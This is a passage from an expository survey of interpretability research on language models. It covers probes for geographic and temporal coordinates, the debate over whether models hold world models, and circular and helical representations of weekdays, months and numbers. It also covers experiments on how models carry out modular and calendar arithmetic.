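A test that removes differences between countries is more informative. For each country, it subtracts the average true coordinates from those of each place, and the probe's average prediction from its prediction for each place, then correlates the two sets of differences across all countries. For example, if the average latitude of French places is 47, Lille, at 51, is 4 degrees north of the average and Marseille, at 43, is 4 degrees south. The country-only predictor scores 0 on this test. On the 6,690 test places that GloVe covers, Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, Pythia-2.8B scored 0.20 and 0.12, and GloVe scored about 0.05 on both.

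Within a country, the differences between the Llama-2 probe's predicted positions are mostly noise. When Barenholtz replaced each prediction with the average prediction for that place's country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

But these low correlations understate what the activations contain. Fitting a probe to the whole world mostly rewards getting countries right, so the probe can miss finer detail. Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country, and fitted a new probe to the remainder. Its R² was close to zero because at most 4 percent of the variance was left to explain, but its correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Further removing what the remainder shared with GloVe lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39.

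This is the paper's best evidence that Llama-2's activations contain finer geographic detail than GloVe's word vectors do. It does not prove that the model has a map, because grouping places by state or province could order them within a large country, just as grouping them by country orders them within the world.

The probes failed when Barenholtz left whole continents out of the fitting set. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than guessing the average, and the static vectors also scored below zero. With the Americas left out, Llama-2-7B's median error in longitude was 152 degrees, enough to move Chicago to the longitude of Afghanistan. Gurnee and Tegmark got better results when they left out single countries, but a missing country usually has neighbors in the fitting set. To place a missing continent, the probe has to extrapolate, which should work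 if one direction in the activations tracks longitude around the whole world. Barenholtz tested only latitude and longitude, so a probe for three-dimensional coordinates on a globe might do better.

Extrapolation in time worked somewhat better. When Barenholtz left out one block of death years at a time, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B, 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B, and below zero for GloVe and Word2Vec.

### The dispute over "world model"

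Gurnee and Tegmark changed their claim between versions. In the abstract of the first version, from October 2023, they contrasted superficial statistics with a coherent model of the process that generates the data, and concluded that language models learn "literal world models". In the published abstract, they contrast superficial statistics with "more coherent and grounded representations" and conclude that the models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". In the text, they add that a map is not itself a causal model of how the world changes. They conjecture that the language model has a causal model built on these ingredients, but they do not show it.

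Barenholtz's objection applies to the weaker claim too. Static vectors are about as clear an example of superficial statistics as there is, yet they pass several of the tests meant to show something deeper. Language models do better than static vectors, but Barenholtz says his comparisons cannot fully determine whether this comes from a richer record of word associations or from something different in kind. He therefore does not conclude that language models have no internal model of the world.

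He also regards his scores as a lower bound on what word associations can provide, because static vectors ignore context and averaging them discards word order. A language model can therefore score higher than static vectors and still contain only word associations. However, the largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B, and larger models may have a better map. His comparisons also don't show whether a model uses the information that a probe finds.

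Those who think the models have a map can point to Llama-2's much smaller errors, the ordering that remains within countries, and the neurons that track location without having been trained to. They can also question whether word statistics and maps are alternatives, since the source of the information does not show what form it takes in the model. A model trained only on text has to learn geography from text, just as a person might learn where cities are by reading newspapers.

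The philosopher Iwan Williams argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) that a match between activations and geography is not enough to show that the activations represent places, because such matches are easy to find. The match may be a coincidence, or the activations may match some pattern in language that in turn resembles geography. On the account he considers, the activations represent places only if the model uses the match and doing so explains its success at a task. He suggests that place cells in a rat's brain, which respond to particular locations, may meet this condition. Several models of how rats plan routes rely on the match between the links among these cells and the distances between places.

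### Changing a city's coordinates inside the model

To find out whether a model uses its map, one can change the coordinates in an activation and see what happens to the output. Chen, Gan and colleagues did this in *More than Correlation* with GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters. They started from a probe f that predicts coordinates from an activation h, and changed the activation in small steps:

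h_{t+1} = h_t − ∂L(f(h_t), Y)/∂h_t

Here L is the probe's error and Y is the target position. Each step moves the activation in the direction that reduces the error fastest. When Y is the city's true position, the steps make the coordinates in the activation more accurate, and reversing the sign makes the coordinates less accurate.

In one experiment, the team trained a classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer, then changed the activations at an earlier layer. The classifier became more accurate when the changes moved cities toward their true positions and less accurate when they moved cities away, while random changes had no effect. When the team moved Tokyo toward Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change its answer. The changes therefore affect the last layer in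 a way that fits geography, but the researchers added the classifier themselves, so the result doesn't show that GPT-Neo itself uses the coordinates.

In the second experiment, the team gave the model sentences such as "Paris is located in the country of", changed the layer 12 activation at the last token of the city's name, and checked whether the model predicted the right next word.

| Direction of change | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Change in top-five accuracy (percentage points) |
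|---|---|---|
| Toward the true position | +0.18 | +0.35 |
| Away from the true position | −49.6 | −69.8 |

(Top-five accuracy counts an answer as correct if it is among the model's five likeliest words.)

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses the coordinates, and suggest that the gain was tiny because the model was already close to its best. But moving the coordinates away from the truth cut accuracy by 49.6 points, to nearly zero, so the model must have started at about 50 percent, with many wrong answers left to correct. Better coordinates corrected almost none of them.

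The large drop is also hard to interpret. Steps toward the true position get smaller as the probe's error shrinks, but nothing limits steps away from it, and 80 of them may produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes. Almost any change that large could ruin the prediction. The team compared their changes with random ones for the classifier but reported no such comparison for next-word prediction.

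Even the Tokyo result fits a model with no map. If the activations held only a separate direction for each country, moving an activation south along the latitude probe would strengthen the directions of southern countries and weaken those of northern ones, which would look like a move across a map. The same problem arises with the neurons that Gurnee and Tegmark switched off. For one of the two space neurons, the ten predictions that worsened most included "Europe" five times, along with "Western" and "Southern" in phrases that probably continued with "Europe". Switching off a neuron that tracks membership in Europe would have the same effect as switching off one that tracks a coordinate.

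Their time neuron provides better evidence, because setting it to different values changed the decade the model predicted. Modell's experiment with release years does too, because it had a specific target. For space, *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports a test with specific targets, though it concerns the arrangement of objects in a described scene. Steering along directions such as "above" or "right" changed the model's answer as intended in 446 of 600 cases. It worked every time for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 5 of 100 cases for "behind".

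Since the steering took place at the last token, just before the answer, it may have made the word "above" more likely without changing where the model represents any object. A question that depends less directly on position would help rule this out. For geography, one could shift the model's representation of Tokyo to the location of Buenos Aires and ask whether July is a winter month in Tokyo.

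## Finding circles and helices for days, months and numbers

A probe can predict a latitude or a date as a single number because both run from low to high. Days of the week and months of the year repeat in a cycle, so researchers fit a probe that predicts two numbers, the sine and cosine of a position on a circle. Similar methods have found a shape for whole numbers made of several circles and a line.

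### Finding the circle of weekdays

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, put each day of the week into the same set of sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They ran the sentences through Llama-3.1-8B and averaged the activations for each day to get seven centroids. Since the templates are the same for every day, the differences between the centroids must come from the days themselves.

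The next step is PCA. The circle is often in the second and third components, so a plot of only the first two can miss it. When Gupta and colleagues used prompts that gave a time as well as a day, the first component mostly tracked the time, and the days formed a ring in the plane of the next two. Neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, compared with 51.4 degrees for even spacing. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels, Michaud and colleagues, describes something similar in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. There the first component is a kind of intensity that sets the radius of the circle, so the whole shape is more like a cone.

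The last step is to fit what Engels and colleagues call a circular probe. It is the matrix P that minimizes

Σ ‖PWx − circle(k)‖², where circle(k) = (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

Here x is an activation from a prompt about day k, W projects it onto the first five principal components, and P maps those five numbers to two. For months, 12 replaces 7. Suppose the probe gives (−0.15, 0.90) for a new activation. The angle of this point is 99.5 degrees, or 1.93 sevenths of a circle. The nearest whole number is 2, which is Wednesday if Monday is 0.

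A good fit is weak evidence by itself, because a probe with thousands of weights could fit a shuffled week just as well. Keeping just five components helps only a little, because a probe with a constant added would still have an average R² of 5/6 when fitted to the centroids of a randomly shuffled week. More prompts about the same seven days would not solve this.

The PCA plot is better evidence, since PCA uses no labels. There are 360 ways to order seven points around a circle, ignoring the starting point and direction, and only one is the order of the week. For the twelve months, there are about 20 million. The correct order is therefore unlikely to appear by chance, even if a researcher looks through several pairs of components for the clearest picture.

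Engels and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find circles for days of the week, months, and years of the 20th century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. In Llama 3 8B, they used prompts such as "Four months from January is" and looked at the activation for the month's name. At many layers, the circle appeared in the first two principal components. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) also found the circles in Llama-3.1-8B, but they argue that the model does calendar arithmetic without them.

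The years from 1900 to 1999 are arranged in a circle even though 1900 does not follow 1999, so a circular arrangement does not prove that a model treats a quantity as a cycle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives sine and cosine components of this kind from how often words occur together.

### Why a circle is not two separate features

A sine and a cosine are enough to describe a circle, so one could object that the model just has two ordinary features. Engels and colleagues answer with a definition. They call a feature with several coordinates reducible if some rotation and shift splits the coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

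- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places, where knowing one says little about the other.
- The feature is a mixture, meaning that in some fixed share of cases b is exactly zero and only a varies, and these cases do not overlap with the rest. Their example is dog breeds, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

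A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either.

The circle of weekdays fails both conditions. Its two coordinates are uncorrelated over the week, but they are not independent. The second coordinate is 0 for Monday, but it cannot be 0 when the first is 0.62, because the day is then Tuesday or Sunday. Rotating the axes does not remove this dependence. The days are not a mixture either, since a straight line passes through at most two of the seven points. If each day had its own perpendicular direction, all seven would be equally far apart, and Monday would be as close to Thursday as to Tuesday.

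Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replace the two conditions with scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the coordinates across all rotations, so it is 0 if some rotation makes them independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around a line. Shapes other than circles can also count as irreducible under these scores. Seven clusters scattered at random over a plane probably would, because their coordinates would be dependent and few lines would pass through more than two of them. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and that the degree of reducibility the scores give may be subjective.

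They keep the superposition hypothesis but let each feature occupy its own small space, such as a plane, instead of a single direction.

### Periods in the vectors for numbers

With numbers, researchers usually do not know in advance which cycles to look for. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, searched for them in GPT-2-XL, which has a single token for every number from 0 to 520. Before the first layer, each of these tokens has a fixed vector, its embedding. If one writes down the first coordinate of all 521 embeddings in numerical order, the result is a sequence, much like a sound recording. A Fourier transform breaks this sequence into waves with different periods. Zhou and colleagues did this for every coordinate and combined the results. For period T, with N numbers whose embeddings are e(n), the strength of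 the wave is the length of the vector

F(T) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πin/T)

"Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition" reports that the Fourier transform of GPT-2-XL's number embeddings has peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The model had been fine-tuned on addition, but the embeddings of other pretrained models showed similar peaks. A copy of GPT-2-XL trained from scratch on addition alone had none.

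Waves with long periods change slowly from one number to the next, so they indicate roughly how large a number is. Waves with short periods indicate remainders. A wave with period 2, for example, separates even numbers from odd ones. A pattern that repeats every five numbers is generally a sum of waves with periods 5 and 2.5, so the period of 2.5 belongs with 5. All four peaks belong to patterns that repeat every ten numbers and so depend only on the last digit.

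### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same periods in activations. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and recorded its activations after the first layer for the numbers 0 to 360. These had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the first principal component also rose roughly in a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two findings in a formula for the activation of a number a:

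h(a) = C B(a)ᵀ

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)], with periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

B(a) is a list of nine numbers, and the matrix C gives each of them a direction in activation space. With a single period, the formula describes a helix, the shape of a spring, because the sine and cosine trace a circle while a moves along the axis. With four periods, four circles share one axis, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalized helix. They reduced the activations to 100 principal components and fitted C by linear regression. Unlike a probe, this regression predicts the activation from the number.

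The formula for the helix has nine terms, so it might fit patterns that are not there. To check this, the researchers fitted the helix to 80 percent of the numbers and patched its predictions for the other 20 percent into addition problems. The predictions restored the right answers better than a baseline made from principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not restore them. In another test, the researchers fitted a helix with period 100 to the numbers that do not end in 3, then located 3, 13 and so on up to 93 on it. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

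The exact list of periods is less certain. The period-2 peak disappeared when Kantamneni and Tegmark included one more number, making 361 in total. A Fourier transform of 361 numbers has no wave with a period of exactly 2, because 361 is odd, so a peak can depend on where the list stops. They kept period 2 because it mattered in their patching experiments, and chose period 100 partly because people count in base 10. A regression also cannot cleanly separate the period-100 wave from the straight line, because the wave's sine has a correlation of −0.78 with the number itself over the numbers 0 to 99.

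Feucht and colleagues provide better support for the list. They fitted sine and cosine probes for every period from 1 to 150 to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on addition problems, and could reliably recover periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 for the sum. Helices also occur for numbers that don't appear in the text. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes one for the character count in an experiment on predicting line breaks.

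### One circle per digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first looked at the mistakes models make in addition. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the model stored each number as a noisy point on a line, near misses should be the most common errors.

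They therefore fitted a separate circular probe for each digit of a number. Each probe places the digit d at an angle of 36d degrees, so 9 is next to 0, and the predicted digits together give the number. They fitted the probes to 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91 percent of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy did not exceed 20 percent. A single circle for the whole value, with 2,000 positions, gave the right number less than 1 percent of the time. That task is harder because the predicted angle must be correct to within 0.09 degrees, compared with 18 degrees for a digit.

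The result for Llama is more interesting because Llama has one token for each number up to 999, and nothing in the token itself shows that 375 contains a 7. Mistral, by contrast, splits numbers into single digits before processing them. The probes also worked to some extent on numbers written as words, although they had never been fitted to words. In Llama's best layer, their accuracy on "zero" to "fifty" was 69 percent.

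### How the angles identify 37

The helix and the digit circles are more similar than they look. For example, the number 37 sits at 37/T × 360 degrees on the circle with period T, after subtracting full turns.

| Period | Angle of 37 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | The number is odd |
| 5 | 144° | It leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | It ends in 7 |
| 100 | 133.2° | It is 37 hundredths of the way from 0 to 100 |

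In principle, the angle on the period-100 circle is enough to identify a number below 100. But 36 and 38 are only 3.6 degrees from 37 on that circle, so a little noise would give the wrong number. Suppose the angle comes out as 140 degrees, which is closest to the angle for 39. The other circles show that the number ends in 7, which leaves 7, 17, 27 and so on. These are 36 degrees apart on the period-100 circle, and the closest to 140 degrees is 37. The number 137 has the same four angles as 37, so only the linear term can distinguish them.

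The circles for 2 and 5 are useful because a linear formula cannot multiply angles. Their angles can be calculated from the period-10 angle, but only by multiplication. For example, doubling 252 degrees gives 144 and multiplying it by five gives 180, after removing full turns. Even and odd digits alternate around the period-10 circle, so no straight line separates them, but the period-2 feature puts them on opposite sides.

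The helix's period-10 circle is the same as Levy and Geva's circle for the last digit, but the tens digit is represented slightly differently. Levy and Geva's circle places the 3 in 37 at 108 degrees, while the helix's period-100 circle places 37 at 133.2 degrees. The extra 25.2 degrees come from the 7, just as the hour hand of a clock moves on from 3 as the minutes pass. Turning the helix's circle back by 16.2 degrees puts every number below 100 closest to the mark for its own tens digit. A probe for the tens digit would therefore also work on a model that had only this smooth circle, as long as there was little noise, so high accuracy does not show which of the two circles a model has.

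Neither description is complete. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried their helix on five other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. On three of them, it captured less of what the model used than the same number of principal components did. They also found that the first principal component jumps at 100, so the formula for two-digit numbers may not work for larger ones.

A number's size also accounts for more of the overall arrangement than the circles might suggest. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) measured how much the representations of different numbers differ. The logarithm of the number explained 55 to 63 percent of the variation in these differences, and the count of digits explained 8 to 15 percent. On a logarithmic scale, 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200. The result for digit count doesn't contradict Levy and Geva, because that measure cannot detect a circle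 for the last digit.

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that a sinusoidal probe, built from sines and cosines, was consistently better than a linear one at recovering exact numbers from embeddings. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings showed few signs of wave patterns. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extended the test to numbers in ordinary sentences and to every layer of six models, and found no model in which the sinusoidal probe did systematically worse than the other probes.

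### When the peaks mislead

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a Fourier peak at period 10 is not enough to conclude that a model represents a number's last digit. It lists the 2024 paper on GPT-2-XL among the studies that drew this conclusion from Fourier peaks. All four researchers who wrote the 2024 paper also worked on *Convergent Evolution*.

Every pretrained language model examined had peaks at 2, 5 and 10, as did the static word vectors GloVe and fastText. The same peaks appear in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

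Fu and colleagues prove that the strength of the waves that repeat every ten numbers is proportional to the variance among ten averages, each taken over the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 that share a last digit. If the strength is zero, the averages are identical, and a linear probe can identify the last digit no better than chance. A peak is therefore necessary for the probe to succeed, but it is not sufficient, because groups of numbers with different averages can still overlap.

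They illustrate this with embeddings that consist of a single number,

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

With A = 5 and B = 0.03, the number 37 is at 5 × 7 + 0.03 × 3 = 35.09. All numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43, so a linear classifier identifies the last digit perfectly. With B = 31, the number 37 moves to 128, and numbers with different last digits alternate along the whole line. A linear classifier can only cut the line into ten intervals, so its accuracy is about 11 percent. The peak at period 10 keeps the same height because changing B moves the averages for all ten last digits by the same amount.

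The same thing happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained several models of 230 to 320 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They fitted linear probes to predict a number's remainder from its embedding. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect probe gives 100. For the last digit, a kappa of 85 means an accuracy of about 87 percent. All the models in this table have peaks at 2, 5 and 10.

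| Model | Change to the training text | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | None | 78 |
| Word2vec | None | 29 |
| LSTM | None | About 0 |
| Transformer | Model sees at most eight numbers at a time | 77 |
| Transformer | Model sees only one number at a time | 45 |
| Transformer | Model sees only two tokens at a time | 41 |
| Transformer | Numbers come from other documents, in their original order | 29 |
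| Transformer | Random numbers, with the same overall frequencies | About 0 |

The transformer is the standard design for language models, the LSTM is an older one that reads text step by step, and Gated DeltaNet is a modern relative of the LSTM. The LSTM's embeddings had stronger waves at period 10 than the transformer's, yet a probe for the last digit did no better than guessing on them. The embeddings vary so much among numbers with the same last digit that this variation obscures the differences between digits. A Fourier spectrum cannot show this, because it sums a wave's strength over all coordinates and discards its direction. When Fu and colleagues gave the LSTM a residual stream like the transformer's, kappa for the last digit rose to 39.

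The changes to the text show that random numbers with the right frequencies are enough to produce the peaks. The last digit becomes readable only if the transformer can learn from the text which numbers occur with which words and other numbers.

The remainders that models learn when trained only on addition depend on how numbers are split into tokens and on the number base. When numbers of up to nine digits were split into groups of three, remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 became almost perfectly readable, but kappa stayed near chance when every number was a single token. A model trained on addition in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead.

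The older findings about well-known models hold up despite this criticism, although the peaks alone did not establish them. In eight pretrained models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, kappa was at least 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Results for other remainders varied much more. For division by 7, Llama 3 8B was at chance and DeepSeek-V3 reached 84. The criticism does not affect Levy and Geva's result, because they tested their probes on held-out numbers.

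Fu and colleagues leave open whether the circles for days and months can mislead in the same way. This is harder to test. A probe for the last digit can be trained on 90 numbers that end in 7 and tested on ten others, but the week has only one Tuesday, which leaves no others for testing.

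## Testing whether the model calculates with the circle

If a model's activations place the months around a circle in calendar order, the model could answer "What month is six months after August?" by starting at August and moving halfway around to February. But a circle can be present in the activations without the model using it to answer. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that GPT-2 has circles for days and months, yet answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months correctly. Researchers first worked out how a network calculates with a circle by analyzing small networks that only do addition.

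### Addition as rotation

Adding hours on a clock is modular addition. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add this way with 113 in place of 12. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. For thousands of passes through the training sums, it did well only on those sums. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 percent.

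They then worked out the method from the network's weights. The network represents each number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It combines two numbers using the trigonometric identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

On a 12-hour clock with 0 at an angle of 0 degrees, 10 is at 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1). For the sum of the two angles, the identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. This is the point at 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. Passing 12 requires no extra step, because 390 degrees and 30 degrees are the same angle.

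In the last step, the network gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which is highest when c is the right answer. A single value of k would leave close competitors. With k = 14, a candidate 8 above the right answer scores 0.998 against 1, because 8 steps cover 112/113 of a full turn. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and this competitor about 1.4.

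Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing or replacing parts of the network's computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the predictions much worse, while removing all other frequencies improved them. When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas built from sines and cosines, the loss rose by only 3 percent. These tests do not depend on Fourier peaks alone, although Fu and colleagues list this paper among those that inferred too much from such peaks.

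### The same circle, another method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and found that similar networks can use the same circle differently. Their networks added modulo 59. In some of them, the calculation started from the average of the two numbers' points:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

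All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the center. On the 12-hour clock, the average for 10 and 3 lies at 15 degrees and the average for 5 and 8 at 195 degrees, on the opposite side of the same line. Both pairs add up to 1 o'clock, so the network only has to identify the line. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the regions closest to each line look like pairs of opposite slices. It gives candidate c the score

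|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor makes the algorithm fail when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because their average is then the center and the factor is zero. On a clock, 1 and 7 average to the center, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are different. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but some come close, and networks compensate by using several circles with different spacing. One Pizza network got 33 percent of sums right with a single circle and 91 percent with three.

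The two algorithms predict different scores, so they are easy to tell apart. When one circle was isolated, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in that network's scores, while the Clock formula explained 75 percent. Which algorithm a network learns depends partly on its attention mechanism, which can multiply two inputs as the Clock requires. When Zhong and colleagues weakened attention, networks learned the Pizza instead, which needs only absolute values.

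A plot of the embeddings would show a circle in both cases, so it could not be used to tell which algorithm the network uses. Modular addition also does not require a circle. By a strict criterion, only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was 6 to 12 percent for those with two to four layers.

### Moving a month around its circle

Language models learn from ordinary text, so they may have no special method for modular addition. Engels and colleagues noted that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B did hardly better than chance on explicit problems such as 5 + 3 (mod 7). But Llama answered 143 of 144 questions about months correctly, and Mistral answered 125. On questions about days, Llama got 29 of 49 right and Mistral got 31.

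To test whether the models calculate with their circles, the team changed the activation at the month's name. For "Four months from January is", they replaced January's point on the circle with, for example, April's, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. If the model uses the circle, it should now favor August. The team computed the new point from the formula for a circle, so the intervention added no other information about April.

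In the early layers, this shifted the scores toward the new answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did, especially for days. It usually worked better than replacing only the first five principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day or month to the last token.

The circle could have come from the labels used to fit the probe, so the team repeated the test with the plane that a sparse autoencoder had found in Mistral. At layer 8, the new answer led the old one by an average of 2.0 points, compared with 2.6 for the fitted probe. At layer 6, the probe fitted at layer 8 had no effect, but the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.3 points. The team also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

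These experiments are good evidence that the models read the day or month from the circle, but they do not show that the models then add by rotating around it. A model that read "month 4" from the circle, added 4 and looked up month 8 would respond to the intervention in the same way.

### Adding with a helix

For ordinary addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that models do something close to rotation. They studied sums of two numbers below 100 in three models, mainly GPT-J, which got 80.5 percent of them right. In their account, attention copies the helices for the two numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then combine these into the helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer.

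The evidence that GPT-J uses these helices comes from patching them into problems with a different first number. At the best layer, patching in the original number's full activation raised the score of the original answer by 8.34, and patching in the fitted helix raised it by 7.21. With the same number of terms as the helix, principal components raised it by 6.13 and a polynomial by 3.09. Removing the helix's directions from the activation harmed performance about as much as removing the whole activation.

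At the last token, a nine-term helix for the sum restored the answer better at some layers than 27 principal components did. GPT-J could solve 80 percent of the problems when only 1 percent of its neurons responded normally and the rest were held at their averages. The team described the input to each neuron in that 1 percent with a formula that combined linear and periodic functions of a, b and a + b. When these formulas replaced the real inputs, the model kept about three-quarters of its performance.

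However, they could not isolate the step in which the model combines two helices into one. They suspect GPT-J uses the same trigonometric identities as the small networks, but any method of adding would produce some representation of the sum, and that representation could be a helix even if the model did not compute it by rotation. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

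### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied some of the same models, including GPT-J, and concluded that the models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. In their account, many neurons each apply a simple rule and raise the scores of answers that fit it. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other rules depend on only one of the two numbers, or on patterns such as both being odd. More rules favor 158 than any other number, though no single rule identifies it.

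About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5 percent of its neurons, were enough for the model to answer correctly. Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60 percent with the problems the rule covers. By this standard, 91 percent of the most important neurons followed at least one of their rules. People noticed these rules in plots of the neurons' activity, so the high percentage shows that the neurons respond to recognizable patterns. Those patterns could still belong to a larger scheme.

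The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds whenever the sum is even follows a simple rule, but its response is also a wave with period 2. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter but regard them as only part of the mechanism. The main question is whether the neurons' contributions combine as the parts of an angle would or simply add up like votes. Answering it requires examining what groups of neurons together write to the residual stream.

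### Six plus August is fourteen

Feucht and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model answers questions about months with ordinary addition. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The model's mistakes suggest that it doesn't calculate only with the circle. On a circle, four months after November is no harder than four months after January, but the model does much worse when the answer falls in the next year. The table gives its accuracy in percent by the size of the sum, counting January and Monday as 1 and using a 24-hour clock. One cycle is 12 months, 7 days or 24 hours.

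| Sum | Months | Days | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one cycle | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| One to two cycles | 68 | 88 | 81 |
| Two to three cycles | 31 | 25 | 18 |

To find where the addition happens, the team used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions in an activation carry a given piece of information. Suppose the original question is "two months after April" and a second one is "six months after October". The search looks for a small set of directions R such that replacing the original activation h₀ with

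h = h₀ + R(Rᵀh₁ − Rᵀh₀)

makes the model answer December, two months after October. Here h₁ is the activation from the second question. The formula replaces what h₀ contains along the directions in R and leaves the rest alone. The model's own weights stay fixed during the search.

Eight directions out of 4,096 were enough for months. At the last token, just before the neurons of layer 18, swapping the month worked for 93 percent of held-out pairs and swapping the number of months for 98 percent. Just after those neurons, the success rate for swapping the month was about 80 percentage points lower, but swapping the whole answer now worked for 85 percent of pairs. The neurons of layer 18 therefore do an important part of the calculation. The same was true for days, hours and plain sums, although the team ran a separate search for each.

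These searches do not show whether the result at layer 18 is a month or a number. To find out, the team patched activations between the two kinds of question, using the directions from both searches:

- **From months to sums.** They took the activation for "six months after August" and patched it into an unrelated addition problem. If layer 18 contained February as a point on a circle of months, the model would have no reason to say 14, but 14 is what it tended to say. Across all the month questions, the patch produced the expected sum more than 60 percent of the time, if one also counts answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114. It never made the model name a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although the answer to both is March.
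- **From sums to months.** They patched the activation for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer February. This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly by itself.

The first test also explains many of the model's mistakes. Among the month questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patch revealed the correct sum 63 percent of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly (10 + 20 = 30 in this example) but failed to convert the sum into a month.

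Nobody had trained the directions to work across the two tasks, so these results are more convincing than the searches alone. The evidence is less clear for days, because the model doesn't seem to count Monday as 1. The patching results fit best if Monday is 5, and the results of a later experiment fit best if Saturday is 0. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

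### Twenty-eight neurons

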